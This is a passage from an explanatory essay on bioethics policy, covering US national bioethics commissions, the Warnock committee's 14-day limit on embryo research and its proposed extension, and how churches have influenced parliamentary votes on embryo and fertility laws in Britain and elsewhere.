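Gray discloses that he had worked on the National Commission's staff and had been a long-term consultant to the President's Commission. He left his own opinions out of the tallies and admits that his methods were unlikely to bring out the harshest criticism. His respondents knew which regulations had changed and which hearings had followed a report, but they could not know what officials would have done without the commission. They also had reason to think well of their own work. With 12 and 14 respondents, one or two answers could move a report from one category to another. Most members of the President's Commission did not reply.

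The survey also left out the people the commissions had failed to persuade. A former spokesperson for the US Catholic bishops, writing for the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research group, recalls testifying before every commission convened after 1980, with results "one might describe as disappointing". The same writer thinks the commissions repeatedly reasoned from moral premises that the administrations they advised did not share. Someone who believes embryos deserve protection would see the smooth adoption of guidelines for embryo research as a defeat, but a survey of the guidelines' drafters would record it as a success.

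### Commissions chosen by presidents

Congress tried again in the late 1980s with a committee under its own control. Like several other efforts of the time, it failed, ending in 1990 without issuing a report because of disputes over abortion, its mandate and its funding. From the mid-1990s, presidents created the national commissions.

President Clinton set up the National Bioethics Advisory Commission in 1995. According to *Reflections on the National Bioethics Advisory Commission and Models of Public Bioethics*, it first met in October 1996 and produced six reports with 120 recommendations before its charter expired in October 2001, on subjects including cloning, embryonic stem cells and research on people with mental disorders. RAND's 2003 study *The National Bioethics Advisory Commission*, by Elisa Eiseman, tracked how the president, Congress, federal agencies, foundations, professional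 societies and other countries responded. According to the publisher's summary, reprinted by the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, Congress had passed no legislation based on the recommendations, but agencies that funded much of the country's research on people, above all the NIH, had adopted several of them in their guidelines.

This matches what happened to *Splicing Life*. A commission's advice has the most influence on an agency that already controls the money and can change its own guidelines, and much less on a legislature. The finding is hard to turn into a success rate, however. "Several" out of 120 is a small share, and some recommendations surely mattered far more than others.

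Presidents have shaped these bodies mainly by choosing who sits on them. Schwartz notes that the president or an official acting on the president's behalf has picked the members in every case so far. According to Gray, Carter chose Morris Abram to chair the President's Commission as thanks for his help in the 1976 election. Because members served staggered terms, Ronald Reagan was able to appoint eight of the 11 members in 1982, while the commission was still working. Some former staff believed that the newcomers had watered down the report on access to health care. Only three members, including Abram, served throughout.

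Gray concluded that a commission should have fixed members and a fixed life, and that a new commission should follow it. Capron, who lived through the same turnover of members, prefers a permanent body with staggered terms. Newcomers tie the commission to the current administration and test whether its draft can convince people who did not write it. Gray's evidence is more direct, since members and staff cited the composition of the President's Commission 27 times as harming its reports and 14 times as helping them. But it comes from one commission during an unusually sharp change of government, and most of the respondents were staff whose drafts the newcomers had questioned.

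In *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan complained that the White House had chosen the chairman, staff director and members of President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics (2001–2009) to reflect Bush's opposition to abortion. Bush had also settled his positions on stem cells and on both reproductive and research cloning without waiting for the council's advice. Caplan thought President Clinton's commission had disappointed too, because the news of Dolly the cloned sheep had overwhelmed it. He proposed that the National Academies and similar bodies appoint most of the members, that Congress approve the chair, and that the commission start with less contentious subjects than embryos.

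Leon Kass, the council's first chairman, wanted its members to set out the competing moral positions in full instead of seeking consensus as other commissions had. He thought this would help people understand the issues better. President Obama's Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues went back to seeking agreement and focused mainly on public discussion and education. It held its final meeting at the end of August 2016.

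The United States appears to have had no national bioethics commission since then, so there would be no equivalent body to take up a question like the one the three religious secretaries raised in 1980. A working group convened by the leadership of the National Academy of Sciences has argued for a new commission in a National Academies paper. A 2026 review, *Activities of national bioethics committees during the COVID-19 pandemic*, contrasts the United States, which never made its national committees permanent, with France, which created the first standing committee in 1983. Successive French presidents have filled vacancies as they arose, and by 2017 the committee had issued more than 120 reports.

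### The argument that commissions narrowed the debate

The sociologist John H. Evans thinks moral critics lost something even when commissions were working well. In *Playing God?* (2002), he argues that American debate about human genetic engineering moved from substantive to formal rationality, terms he takes from Max Weber. Substantive rationality concerns ends, such as whether people should try to improve the human species. Formal rationality takes an end, such as relieving suffering, for granted and looks for the best means to it.

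Wolpe (2003), in *Review of John H. Evans, Playing God?*, summarises Evans's account of how debate over genetics narrowed. In the 1960s some geneticists spoke openly about improving humanity, which brought them into conflict with theologians, who regarded the proper goals of human life as their subject. The theologians alarmed the public, and legislators began to consider restrictions. Scientists then limited their claims to curing disease, lobbied against regulation and steered the argument towards advisory commissions with limited power. Bioethicists filled seats on those commissions and, on this view, came to serve the scientists' goals. By the end, public bodies discussed safety and consent, and hardly anyone in them asked what the technology was for.

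The evidence is a study of citations, which show whose arguments writers on genetic engineering thought worth answering and which groups relied on one another. Wolpe says the analysis covers 1959 to 1974, when scientists and theologians competed for authority. Lammers (2002), who reviewed the book for a Christian magazine, says in *Squelching moral debate* that the data end in 1995, before Bush's council existed. Lammers regretted the loss of religious voices and added that the public had lost its say too. Legislators feared the subject and doubted their own expertise, so they handed it to commissions and stopped discussing it themselves.

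Wolpe admired Evans's book but disputed much of it. Evans counts as bioethicists only those who argue about means. This excludes people whom the field regards as its founders, such as Paul Ramsey and Joseph Fletcher, and makes his conclusion partly true by definition. Bioethicists constantly debate ultimate goals in books, newspapers and broadcasts. The commissions also wrote a good deal about human dignity, in language that resembles older codes of research ethics such as the Nuremberg Code. Wolpe's main reply is that citizens of a liberal democracy hold different views about the purpose of life and argue about them in newspapers, pulpits and workplaces, so a presidential commission is probably better off leaving ultimate goals alone.

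Evans is right about what the commissions tended to leave out, and some of the best evidence comes from people who served on them. Capron describes *Splicing Life* as having calmed the more frenzied worriers and protected the field from draconian laws. In *Public Practices and Personal Perspectives*, Kaebnick (2017) recalls John Arras, a member of Obama's commission, remarking that it is hard for such a body not to do "paint-by-numbers ethics". Kaebnick takes this to mean listing general and fairly uncontroversial principles to support mostly procedural recommendations.

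The account of motives is weaker, because citations show whom writers answered but not whether scientists wanted commissions in order to escape theologians. Some leading scientists wanted no commission at all. Brian and Cook-Deegan report that the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg told Congress that one would obstruct progress. Congress created a commission because of the syphilis scandal, and in 1980 the churches themselves asked for wider public discussion of genetic engineering.

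Commissions were also open to theologians. The law that created the President's Commission listed theology among the fields members could come from, and Rabbi Siegel was one of Reagan's appointees. But theologians sat as individuals and did not speak for any church, and *Splicing Life* recast their concerns in secular terms. "Displaced" seems too strong a word, though theologians did lose the power to decide what the argument was about.

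Wolpe's reply is strongest on who appoints the members. The power to appoint a commission should not let a president choose an official view of what human beings are for. Bush's council, which came closest to what Evans wanted, shows the danger. As Lammers noted, it included people who would raise questions of purpose, and its reports had titles such as *Beyond Therapy: Biotechnology and the Pursuit of Happiness*. But opponents could dismiss its discussions because the president had chosen its members, and his policies did not depend on those discussions.

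The reply is less good at explaining how a debate in pulpits and newspapers reaches lawmakers. Schwartz argues that commissions help set the agenda by marking some ethical questions as pressing and passing over others. If a legislature refers a technology to a commission that considers only consent and safety, no public body considers whether the technology's goals are good.

A commission can also discuss ends without trying to settle them. The National Commission published its members' dissents. Capron argues that a well-written report can present every opposing view and still justify the recommendations its members agree on. A commission on genetic engineering could have reported what religious and secular critics thought the technology was for and where they disagreed, then recommended rules for the uses that almost everyone accepted. Reporting the disagreements would have reduced its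 influence somewhat, because unanimity makes a commission more persuasive. It would also have returned the hardest choice to elected politicians, who, Capron observes, sometimes use a commission to get rid of an issue they only want to appear to take seriously.

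## The Warnock committee and the 14-day limit on embryo research

Britain had no standing ethics commission and no law on IVF or embryo research when Warnock's committee began work in 1982. Warnock was a philosopher and a former headmistress of a girls' school, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*. The committee's 16 members included doctors, lawyers and a professor of theology. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, was the most senior scientist among them.

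The government published the committee's report on 18 July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). The report's best-known recommendation, the 14-day limit, became law six years later. The members never settled the moral status of the embryo, and a large majority of letters from the public opposed the research, but the rule the committee produced has lasted for more than 35 years.

### What the committee heard

Nearly 300 organisations and individuals working in the field sent the committee evidence, and the public sent another 695 letters and submissions. *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence* (Hammond-Browning, 2015) analyses the 97 organisational submissions that dealt with embryo research. It found that 33 supported the research, 36 opposed it and 28 gave no clear opinion. Most of this evidence later went missing from the House of Commons Library, so other researchers can't easily check the count.

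The letters the public sent in were less evenly divided. In the health department's files, Franklin found a one-page tally that members had in front of them in November 1983. Eight letters supported IVF, 123 opposed either IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. The tally is poor evidence of what most people thought, because people who write to an inquiry are not a cross-section of the country and the anti-abortion movement was well organised at the time. But it showed members how much hostility to expect.

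The opponents disagreed about why the research was wrong. The Catholic bishops wrote that each new life was that of "a human being with potential", not a potential human being. The Royal College of General Practitioners and a joint committee of Catholic doctors argued that experiments were unethical partly because an embryo could not consent. Hammond-Browning replies that a newborn baby can't consent either, yet the law allows some research on young children. The Baptist Union, the Presbyterian Church in Ireland and the United Free Church of Scotland would accept research only if the embryo might benefit or could still lead to a pregnancy. The Scottish Episcopal Church thought that an agent could consent on an embryo's behalf. Some of the firmest opposition was secular, including that of the law faculty at Southampton University, which wanted Parliament to prohibit the experiments.

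The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, by contrast, held that the value of an embryo rises gradually, from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth. Research could therefore be justifiable if it aimed to prevent suffering, had a good prospect of eventually saving lives, took place only at the earliest stages and treated the embryo with respect. Hammond-Browning found no other submission that put this gradualist position so clearly, and the majority of the committee eventually recommended something close to it. It is unclear whether the committee got the idea from the rabbis, because its report does not explain how members weighed any particular submission.

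Most supporters of the research wanted limits too. The medical faculty at Glasgow wanted it to stop before the embryo implants in the womb. The Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh suggested a limit of 21 days. The Maternity Alliance, a charity, backed 14 days, partly because the embryo has not developed a nervous system by then.

### From a moral question to a number

The members had agreed that when life begins was a matter of belief as much as science, so they asked instead how it was right to treat an embryo. In a background paper for the autumn of 1983, the committee's civil servants listed possible cut-off points at five or six days, when implantation begins, at 11 or 12 days, when it ends, and at 14 days. They warned that supporters of research tended to choose a cut-off according to how long scientists could keep an embryo alive, so a technical breakthrough could remove the reason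 for it. A lasting limit would have to be based on a change in the embryo itself.

Warnock privately told the civil servants that she could find no objection to experiments at any stage. Jenny Croft, the committee's secretary, recorded this in a memo and added that Warnock seemed to recognise that public feeling required controls and probably a cut-off. The people who had written those hostile letters therefore did much to bring about the limit, although they had asked for something much stricter.

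The committee spent the whole of 9 November 1983 on embryo research. Members had a short account of the first days of development, with a 12-stage diagram. At first, each cell can grow into a complete embryo. After a few days the cells form a hollow ball, the blastocyst. Only a small cluster inside it will become the fetus, and most of the rest will form the placenta and membranes. The civil servants called this cluster "the embryo proper". Franklin argues that this distinction changed the discussion, because members could now ask when a distinct embryo first appears and tie the limit to that point.

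McLaren had also given members a paper on where to draw the line, which described the proposed landmarks. Nobody has found the paper, but Franklin thinks it was very probably the basis of the committee's whole approach, because McLaren published an article with the same title and a very similar argument in 1984. That evidence is circumstantial, but Warnock's recollections support the idea. She praised McLaren's "genius as a teacher" and said that everything had followed once members had McLaren's account of development in their heads.

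The committee agreed on the 14-day limit at its December meeting, though the rule is often dated to the November one. In November members had not yet chosen a number of days. They had in mind a licensing system like the one planned for animal experiments, and had reached a view on research with every type of embryo except those made specially for research. The Home Office's chief inspector had suggested a limit of 20 days, and Croft expected the committee to choose a much earlier limit. In December some members proposed 14 days because they believed scientists widely regarded it as reasonable.

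Before the Warnock committee recommended the 14-day limit, the Medical Research Council, which funds much of Britain's medical research, and the British Medical Association had already put it in their guidelines. A US federal ethics board had arrived at the same limit in 1979. Religious and other critics helped to ensure that there would be a limit, but scientists and doctors largely decided what it would be.

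The biological reason for choosing 14 days was the primitive streak. This is a line of cells that begins to form at about that time at one end of the embryonic disc, the flat plate from which the body develops. Before it appears, an embryo can still split into identical twins or fail to form a fetus at all, so nobody can tell whether there will be one individual, two or none. Croft recalled Warnock making this point when the committee discussed individuality, and thought it persuaded most members that 14 days "was as good a cut-off point as any".

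### The dissents

Seven of the 16 members dissented on embryo research. Three opposed any research that stopped an embryo from implanting, writing that it was "wrong to create something with the potential for becoming a human person" and then deliberately destroy it. The other four would allow research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, but objected to making embryos for research. The first three must have objected to that as well, so at most nine members can have supported allowing it.

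All 16 members agreed that the law should give the human embryo some protection. The majority wanted the law to require scientists to have a licence to handle embryos, ban placing an embryo used in research in a woman's womb, and stop research at 14 days.

### Why the line worked

Warnock said in a 2008 interview with Franklin and the embryologist Martin Johnson that the committee wanted a limit anyone could check by counting "the days on the calendar". A limit based only on development would have led to disputes, because another scientist could claim to have found a more important landmark, or a laboratory could say that its embryo was developing late. Under the 1990 Act, scientists must stop after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, so they get no extra time if an embryo develops slowly.

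The committee's first recommendation was for a licensing body, and the Act created one, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility clinics and embryo research across the United Kingdom. Embryo research without a licence is a crime, and the HFEA cannot license work past the limit. By law, its chair and at least half its members must come from outside embryo research and fertility medicine. Baroness Deech, a former chair, told the House of Lords in June 2026 that her school had not even taught the "facts of life". She described the job as explaining to the public, in language everyone could understand, what was happening and what the ethical problems were (Hansard, 2026).

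Governments could also refer each new technique to the HFEA. It approved making stem cells from spare embryos, cloning embryos for research, creating embryos from human cells and animal eggs, and combining genetic material from two women to avoid inherited disease. Extensive public consultation accompanied these decisions. The political scientists Sheila Jasanoff and Ingrid Metzler, whom Franklin quotes, contrast this with the public uproar and political deadlock over similar questions in Germany and the United States.

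Critics can read the same record as a slippery slope. The National Children's Home, a charity, warned the committee that if society accepted genetic manipulation to prevent disease, it would struggle to stop people from extending it to traits such as intelligence. British clinics don't do this. But by March 2015 the HFEA had approved testing and selecting embryos for more than 300 genetic conditions, and Hammond-Browning concedes that some of the fear may have come true.

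The most important factor was probably how little scientists gave up. Researchers could do most of the useful work on infertility and inherited disease in the first two weeks, and laboratories of the time could keep a human embryo alive for only about half that long. Hammond-Browning quotes the bioethicist Sarah Chan, who described a "fortuitous intersection" of scientific usefulness, features of the embryo that much of the public thought important, and a cut-off that was at least superficially plausible. The committee would have had a much harder time if it had needed to stop work already under way.

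### Three objections and Warnock's replies

Some critics called the line arbitrary. The philosopher John Harris argued that if an embryo matters because of what it could become, it has that potential before the primitive streak as much as after it, and that the streak only shows how many people might result. Opponents in Parliament and the anti-abortion movement also said that "pre-embryo", the term supporters of research used for the first two weeks, rested on a spurious distinction. Croft later conceded much of this, telling Franklin that "there isn't really a point at which the embryo becomes special" and calling the justification for 14 days "tortuous".

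Warnock replied that "the essential thing was to have a line". The committee had described how embryos develop and picked a day that the description made reasonable, without claiming that an embryo was completely different after 14 days. This seems a good defence of the rule as a law. Britain's 24-week limit for most abortions also sets a fixed point in a gradual process, and Franklin adds that a limit is easier to revise when people know it was a choice. But Harris's criticism still stands if the rule is taken as a claim about when an embryo starts to matter morally.

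People who believe that life is sacred from conception objected more fundamentally that the rule allowed killing as long as it happened early. The anti-abortion group LIFE called the report's treatment of their case "inadequate to the point of dishonesty" and thought even the dissenting members "weak-kneed". Warnock accepted that such people would never agree. She wanted a policy that was "if not right then at least all right" to the largest number of people. This will not satisfy anyone who thinks an embryo is a person, because wide acceptance does not make killing a person permissible.

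Hammond-Browning defends the committee on more practical grounds. If the government had asked it to settle the embryo's moral status, the members would probably never have agreed on a report. If they had agreed that the embryo has full moral status from conception, Parliament would have had to reconsider the Abortion Act of 1967.

The objection that has gained the most force over time is that the rule held only while it did not restrict research. The philosopher Anna Smajdor, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, says that it had little if any effect on scientists' freedom when Parliament passed it, and that scientists began to call for an extension once growing embryos for longer seemed feasible. She suggests that it may never have been a moral constraint, only a signal to the public that some things were off limits.

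Croft said the committee's members did not want to justify the 14-day limit by how long laboratories could keep embryos alive, because that justification would collapse when "some clever person" kept them going for 21 days. The committee tied the limit to the primitive streak instead, a reason that better equipment would not undermine. Events since 2016 have tested whether that reason was strong enough.

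### A limit that laboratories could reach

By then the rule had spread well beyond Britain. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands put a 14-day limit in their laws in the early 2000s, and China included one in its research guidelines in 2003. Most countries that allow embryo research have adopted the limit in some form, but few have a regulator with powers as broad as the HFEA's.

In 2016 two research groups, one in Britain and one at Rockefeller University in New York, reported keeping human embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body that studies the ethics of biology and medicine, wrote in June 2026 that researchers now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it, not because the embryos would die. The rule has therefore restricted research for several years, and British scientists have kept to it. This counts against the strongest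 version of Smajdor's argument, but it also fits her observation that pressure to change the rule grew as soon as it began to restrict anyone.

Pressure to change the limit built slowly at first. The Nuffield Council held a workshop on the 2016 results, and its former chair, Jonathan Montgomery, concluded that Parliament was unlikely to change the law without a much clearer scientific case, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines influence laboratories worldwide, removed culture beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit, but said that such research would need public support and would have to be allowed by local law.

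Others have proposed 28 days. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended this for Dutch law, and Bristows' *Human embryo research*, a law firm's note, describes the two weeks after day 14 as a "black box" that could hold clues to miscarriage and congenital disorders. The HFEA, which Parliament created to enforce the 14-day limit, also recommended 28 days in 2024, as BioNews' *NCOB director calls for modernisation of embryo and fertility research regulations* reports. The HFEA knows the research better than anyone else in government, but critics who trusted it to keep the limit have some reason to feel let down.

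### Embryos that are not embryos

Scientists can now also study early development with stem cell-based embryo models, which are structures grown from human stem cells that imitate the early stages of an embryo. Nobody fertilises an egg to make them, so the 14-day limit has no starting day. They currently fall outside British regulation of embryo research. In 2024 the charity Progress Educational Trust and Cambridge Reproduction, a research network at Cambridge University, published a voluntary code of practice for work on them.

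Embryo models reopen the question that the Warnock committee avoided. If a model closely resembles an embryo, someone must decide whether the resemblance matters morally, and the primitive streak may not help them decide. Australia treated the models as embryos in law, which the Nuffield Council says has effectively halted the research there. The council wants Parliament to state that the models are distinct from embryos and to ban placing them in a human or animal womb. Progress Educational Trust's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* adds the condition that scientists should not develop models capable of feeling pain or awareness. The Nuffield Council also proposes a trial scheme in which regulators could test lighter forms of oversight. It fears that a voluntary code may not be enough if the science advances beyond what the public accepts.

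### The position in Britain in late 2026

The law has not changed. In July 2025 the health minister Baroness Merron told the House of Lords that her department had "no current plans" to extend the 14-day limit (Parallel Parliament, *Human Embryo Experiments*, 2025). A year later the government said it was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation, but the exchange was about unproven extras that clinics sell to patients (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*). In the June 2026 debate Deech asked for a parliamentary select committee to examine the HFEA's proposals for a new law. The HFEA's briefing for that debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), describes much of the 1990 Act as still fit for purpose and other parts as increasingly out of date.

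On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics recommended a new upper limit of 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go past 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the HFEA would approve and enforce that limit. The council chose 30 days so that scientists could study the first stages of organ formation and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The new limit would allow research on the developing nervous system, whereas the Maternity Alliance had defended 14 days in 1983 because the nervous system had not yet started to develop.

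The council kept most of the Warnock design, with a fixed limit in law, a licence and a regulator, but it consulted the public differently. The Warnock committee had relied on people who chose to write in. For the new review, organisers brought together more than 100 people broadly representative of the population and held separate conversations with groups that medical research often leaves out. An earlier British exercise had also found support for an extension, although BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports that participants worried a longer limit could lead to the genetic engineering of humans.

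Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, welcomed the review and said the limit was an ethical question for society, not a scientific one. Smajdor objects that the participants learned about the benefits of longer research from scientists, who would gain most directly from the change. She thinks scientists made exaggerated promises about embryonic stem cells decades ago, and that the public must now judge similar promises about miscarriage and congenital disease.

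Her criticism also applies to the 1980s, since the Warnock committee learned its embryology from McLaren, who supported the research. Lay people can't debate an embryo's development unless someone explains it, but a public panel could also hear from scientists who doubt the benefits, and from religious and secular opponents, before reaching a view.

Opponents of a longer limit still have one legal argument. *A briefing on the HFEA consultation*, from the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, a Catholic research institute, points out that respect for the embryo's "special status" remains the stated basis of British legislation. A government that wants to extend the limit will have to explain to Parliament how an embryo can keep that status if researchers may study it for 30 days instead of 14.

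## How churches have won and lost votes on embryos and fertility treatment

Extending the 14-day limit would take a vote in Parliament, and churches have been contesting votes of this kind since the 1980s. They have won some and lost others, and the size of their congregations does not explain the difference. Grzymala-Busse attributes it largely to institutional access, which churches get only if they have a reputation for standing above party politics.

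### How a church gets inside the state

Governments don't like sharing power, so they grant institutional access only when they fear for their own survival. A church can then help by urging people to be patient and telling them that a new regime deserves their loyalty. Ireland's first governments after independence in 1922 badly wanted this support. The Catholic Church came to control most schools, hospitals and welfare, and John Charles McQuaid, a future archbishop of Dublin, helped to draft the 1937 constitution. Poland's communist rulers made similar concessions after the unrest of 1956 and 1980–81, and their joint commission with the bishops continued after communist rule ended.

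Public trust alone was not enough. Croatians widely admired their church in the 1990s, but Franjo Tudjman's government did not need the church's help to survive and gave it no such role.

The Vatican opposed Italian unification in the nineteenth century and forbade Catholics to take part in the new state's politics, so the church could not easily claim to speak for the nation. After the Second World War it allied itself with the Christian Democrats, who governed for nearly five decades. The party paid for Catholic hospitals and schools, but it also built up its own networks of state firms and jobs, and then relied less on the church to win votes. Italians voted in referendums to keep divorce legal in 1974 and abortion legal in 1981, both against the church's wishes.

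Grzymala-Busse gave Ireland an influence score of 8 and Italy 4. She gave the point for policy only where a law matched church teaching and legislators justified it in those terms.

| Subject | Ireland | Italy |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 2 | 1 |
| Divorce | 2 | 0 |
| Religion in schools | 2 | 1 |
| Stem cells and assisted reproduction | 2 | 1 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0 | 1 |

Ireland's two points for stem cells are questionable. The article's table lists the research as illegal, but according to the text, politicians refused to legislate and left its legal status unclear. Church representatives sat on hospital ethics boards, and many medical staff depended on the church's approval for their jobs, so there was little pressure for a law. Ireland passed its first law regulating assisted reproduction in 2024, long after the church had lost much of its standing in the child abuse scandals of the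 1990s.

### The statistical test

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Grzymala-Busse ran regressions on 24 to 29 countries. A regression estimates how much each factor matters when the others stay the same. She measured moral authority by the share of people in a 2003 survey who thought that belonging to the main religion was important to being, for example, truly Polish. She recorded institutional access and alliances with parties each as present or absent. The other factors were church attendance, national income, the Catholic share of the population and public attitudes to religious influence on politics.

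Countries whose churches had institutional access scored about 2.2 points higher on the ten-point scale. Party alliances made no detectable difference. Accounting for access reduced the estimated effect of moral authority by about a third, as expected if authority works partly by helping churches gain access to the state. By a separate estimate, 28 per cent of authority's effect runs through access.

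The test supports the argument, but not strongly. Leaving out public attitudes, which allowed four more countries into the sample, cut the benefit of access to 1.3 points. The measures of access and influence also overlap. A church that runs state-funded schools counts as having access, and state funding of church schools counts as a policy success under education. Some of the link between access and influence therefore exists by definition. The Irish and Italian histories are better evidence because they show whether access or influence came first.

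### Fink's comparison of embryo laws

In George Tsebelis's theory of lawmaking, a "veto player" is anyone who must agree before a policy can change, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner. A church has no such formal position, so the political scientist Simon Fink proposed treating it as a "societal" veto player, able to block laws through its hold on society. *Not So Much Societal*, a study of abortion and IVF politics in Poland, finds this inadequate there because the Polish church can put pressure on parties and state bodies directly, which fits Grzymala-Busse's account.

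Fink also compared rules on embryo research across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. Fink tested the usual explanations for policy differences between countries: governing parties, political institutions, economic interests and national culture. Together they explained the variation rather well, except in Germany, where the law was stricter than they would suggest.

Party politics seems to matter more in Fink's results than in Grzymala-Busse's, but Fink measured how strict a law was, while Grzymala-Busse measured whether a church got its way. A country can have a strict law for reasons that have little to do with its churches. Weiberg's *Comparing Religion and Moral Politics in Western Europe and the United States* found religious influence on embryo laws in nearly all the countries studied, but powerful religious parties mattered less than whether one or two churches dominated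 religious life.

### Britain in 1985: a majority without a law

Opponents of embryo research won their biggest parliamentary victory in Britain on 15 February 1985, seven months after the Warnock report. Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1985) records a petition that day from a clergyman and more than a thousand other people in Kettering, who affirmed that a newly fertilised embryo is "a real, living individual human being". MPs then debated the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist and former Conservative minister, had introduced. The bill would have made it a crime to possess a human embryo except to help a named woman have a child.

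The bill passed its second reading, the vote on its general principle, by 238 to 66, with support from Labour, Liberal, Scottish National and Conservative members. The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) said the vote had probably destroyed any chance of a law based on Warnock's compromise.

But Powell's was a private member's bill. These bills get only a few Fridays of debating time, so a determined minority can talk until the time runs out. Andrew Bowden, a Conservative who supported the bill, won the right to propose a motion on 7 June and used it to ask for unlimited time. The Labour MP Dennis Skinner first proposed calling a by-election in Brecon and Radnor, which took precedence under the rules of the House. Hansard's *Commons Sitting of 7 June 1985* (1985) lists two votes and 25,580 words of debate on the by-election. Bowden rose at 2.15 p.m., 15 minutes before the end of the day's business,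 and the bill failed.

Another Conservative, Ken Hargreaves, tried to revive the bill the next year. He complained in Hansard that Britain must be the only western country where bills with a huge majority failed because of a minority's tactics. He had reason to be annoyed, though the government could have given the bill time and didn't.

### The campaign for research

The delay gave researchers time to organise. In November 1985 scientists, doctors, MPs and patients founded a campaign called Progress, the forerunner of today's Progress Educational Trust. Earlier that year the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority. It had no legal power, but it let supporters say that scientists were already working responsibly under supervision.

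The campaign moved the argument from the embryo to the people research might help. When the House of Lords discussed the government's plans in January 1988, the Labour peer David Ennals spoke about his contacts with the National Association for the Childless, a patients' group (Hansard (1988)). He said research could make IVF more successful, help to explain miscarriage and reduce the number of children with inherited diseases. He added that it might also spare some women an abortion, a shrewd argument to make to people who opposed embryo research because they opposed abortion.

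Ennals repeatedly said "pre-embryo", and described it as smaller than the point of a pin. This made an early embryo sound like something that came before a human being. Not everyone who objected to the word opposed the research. David Davies, a former editor of the journal *Nature* who had sat on Warnock's committee, accused the scientists who adopted it of manipulating language. Parliament eventually used the word "embryo" in the Act, but it allowed the research.

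The government took no side on embryo research. Its plan offered Parliament two alternative clauses, one banning the research and the other allowing it under licence for up to 14 days. Members would have a free vote, without instructions from their parties. Under either clause, cloning, animal-human hybrids and attempts to create people with predetermined characteristics would be crimes, so supporters of research could agree with opponents about the most alarming possibilities before the vote.

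### An archbishop supports the research

John Habgood, the Archbishop of York and the second most senior bishop in the Church of England, disagreed with the Catholic bishops about the embryo. He had been a physiologist before he was ordained. He told the Lords that Christians did not have to believe that a human being comes into existence in an instant, any more than they had to believe in a historical Adam and Eve. He saw becoming human as a gradual process, and supported research on embryos in its earliest stages.

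Habgood's support mattered because many people expected a bishop to oppose embryo research. A Christian peer or MP could now vote for it without feeling that this meant voting against Christianity, and opponents could no longer present the choice as one between faith and science. Nobody can say how many votes he changed, but the Lords chose the clause allowing research by 234 to 80 on 8 February 1990, a majority too large to have depended on him alone.

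His part in the debate also fits poorly with Grzymala-Busse's scheme. Church of England bishops sit in the House of Lords by right, which is institutional access by the article's own definition, yet Britain scored only 1 out of 10. The index is based on whether laws match church teaching, so it would not count a senior cleric's use of his seat to help a technology win approval.

On 23 April 1990, the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow embryo research. Four days earlier, *Nature* had published a paper by Alan Handyside, Robert Winston and colleagues in London. They had tested embryos from couples at risk of passing on serious diseases that mainly affect boys, transferred only female ones, and achieved pregnancies. MPs could now see a benefit that scientists had been promising for years.

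The 1990 result is often described as a reversal, but most of the change since 1985 seems to have come from MPs who had stayed away from the earlier vote, which was held on a Friday. About 250 more members voted in 1990. The number voting for a ban fell by only 45, while the number voting for research rose by almost 300. An election in between had changed some of the membership. Those who voted with Powell in 1985 made up little more than a third of the House.

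### Later British votes

In 2008 Parliament updated the 1990 Act. The most disputed part allowed scientists to make embryos by putting human genetic material into animal eggs, because human eggs for research were scarce. The government had first proposed a ban but dropped it after scientists, medical charities and patient groups objected. Cardinal Keith O'Brien, the leader of Scotland's Catholic bishops, devoted his Easter sermon to attacking the bill, and several Catholic ministers were known to be unhappy with it.

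The prime minister, Gordon Brown, conceded a free vote to Labour MPs on the most sensitive clauses, but MPs still rejected a ban on the mixed embryos by 336 to 176 and passed the bill that October by 355 to 129. Laboratories then made little use of the new freedom, though this was due less to the cardinal's opposition than to the difficulty of getting funding and the discovery of a better way to make similar stem cells, using adult tissue.

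The 2015 vote concerned mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria produce a cell's energy and carry a small amount of DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. If this DNA is faulty, doctors can put the parents' main genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo that has healthy mitochondria. The Catholic Church opposed the technique, partly because one version destroys embryos. The Church of England did not reject it in principle, but its medical ethics adviser wanted more research on safety before Parliament acted.

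Families affected by mitochondrial disease campaigned for the change, including Sharon Bernardi, from Sunderland, who had lost all seven of her children. The Anglican argument for waiting was reasonable, but it was hard to make against parents whose children had died. The Commons approved the technique by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

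### Germany: strict law and broad agreement

The German parliament, the Bundestag, passed its Embryo Protection Act in the same year as Britain's law, with almost the opposite result. The Act makes it a crime to use an embryo for any purpose that does not help to preserve it, or to fertilise an egg except to make the woman it came from pregnant. Doctors may transfer no more than three embryos in one cycle. The law deals with the dispute over research on spare embryos largely by trying to prevent spare embryos from being created.

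Both main German churches wanted strict protection for embryos and issued a joint declaration on the protection of life in 1989. An essay published by the American Institute for Contemporary German Studies (AICGS, 2011) describes a high degree of agreement between religious and secular Germans. The churches were politically weak on many other issues, but here the Christian Democrats, much of the secular left and especially the Greens shared their position. The Greens worried about what new technologies might do to human dignity.

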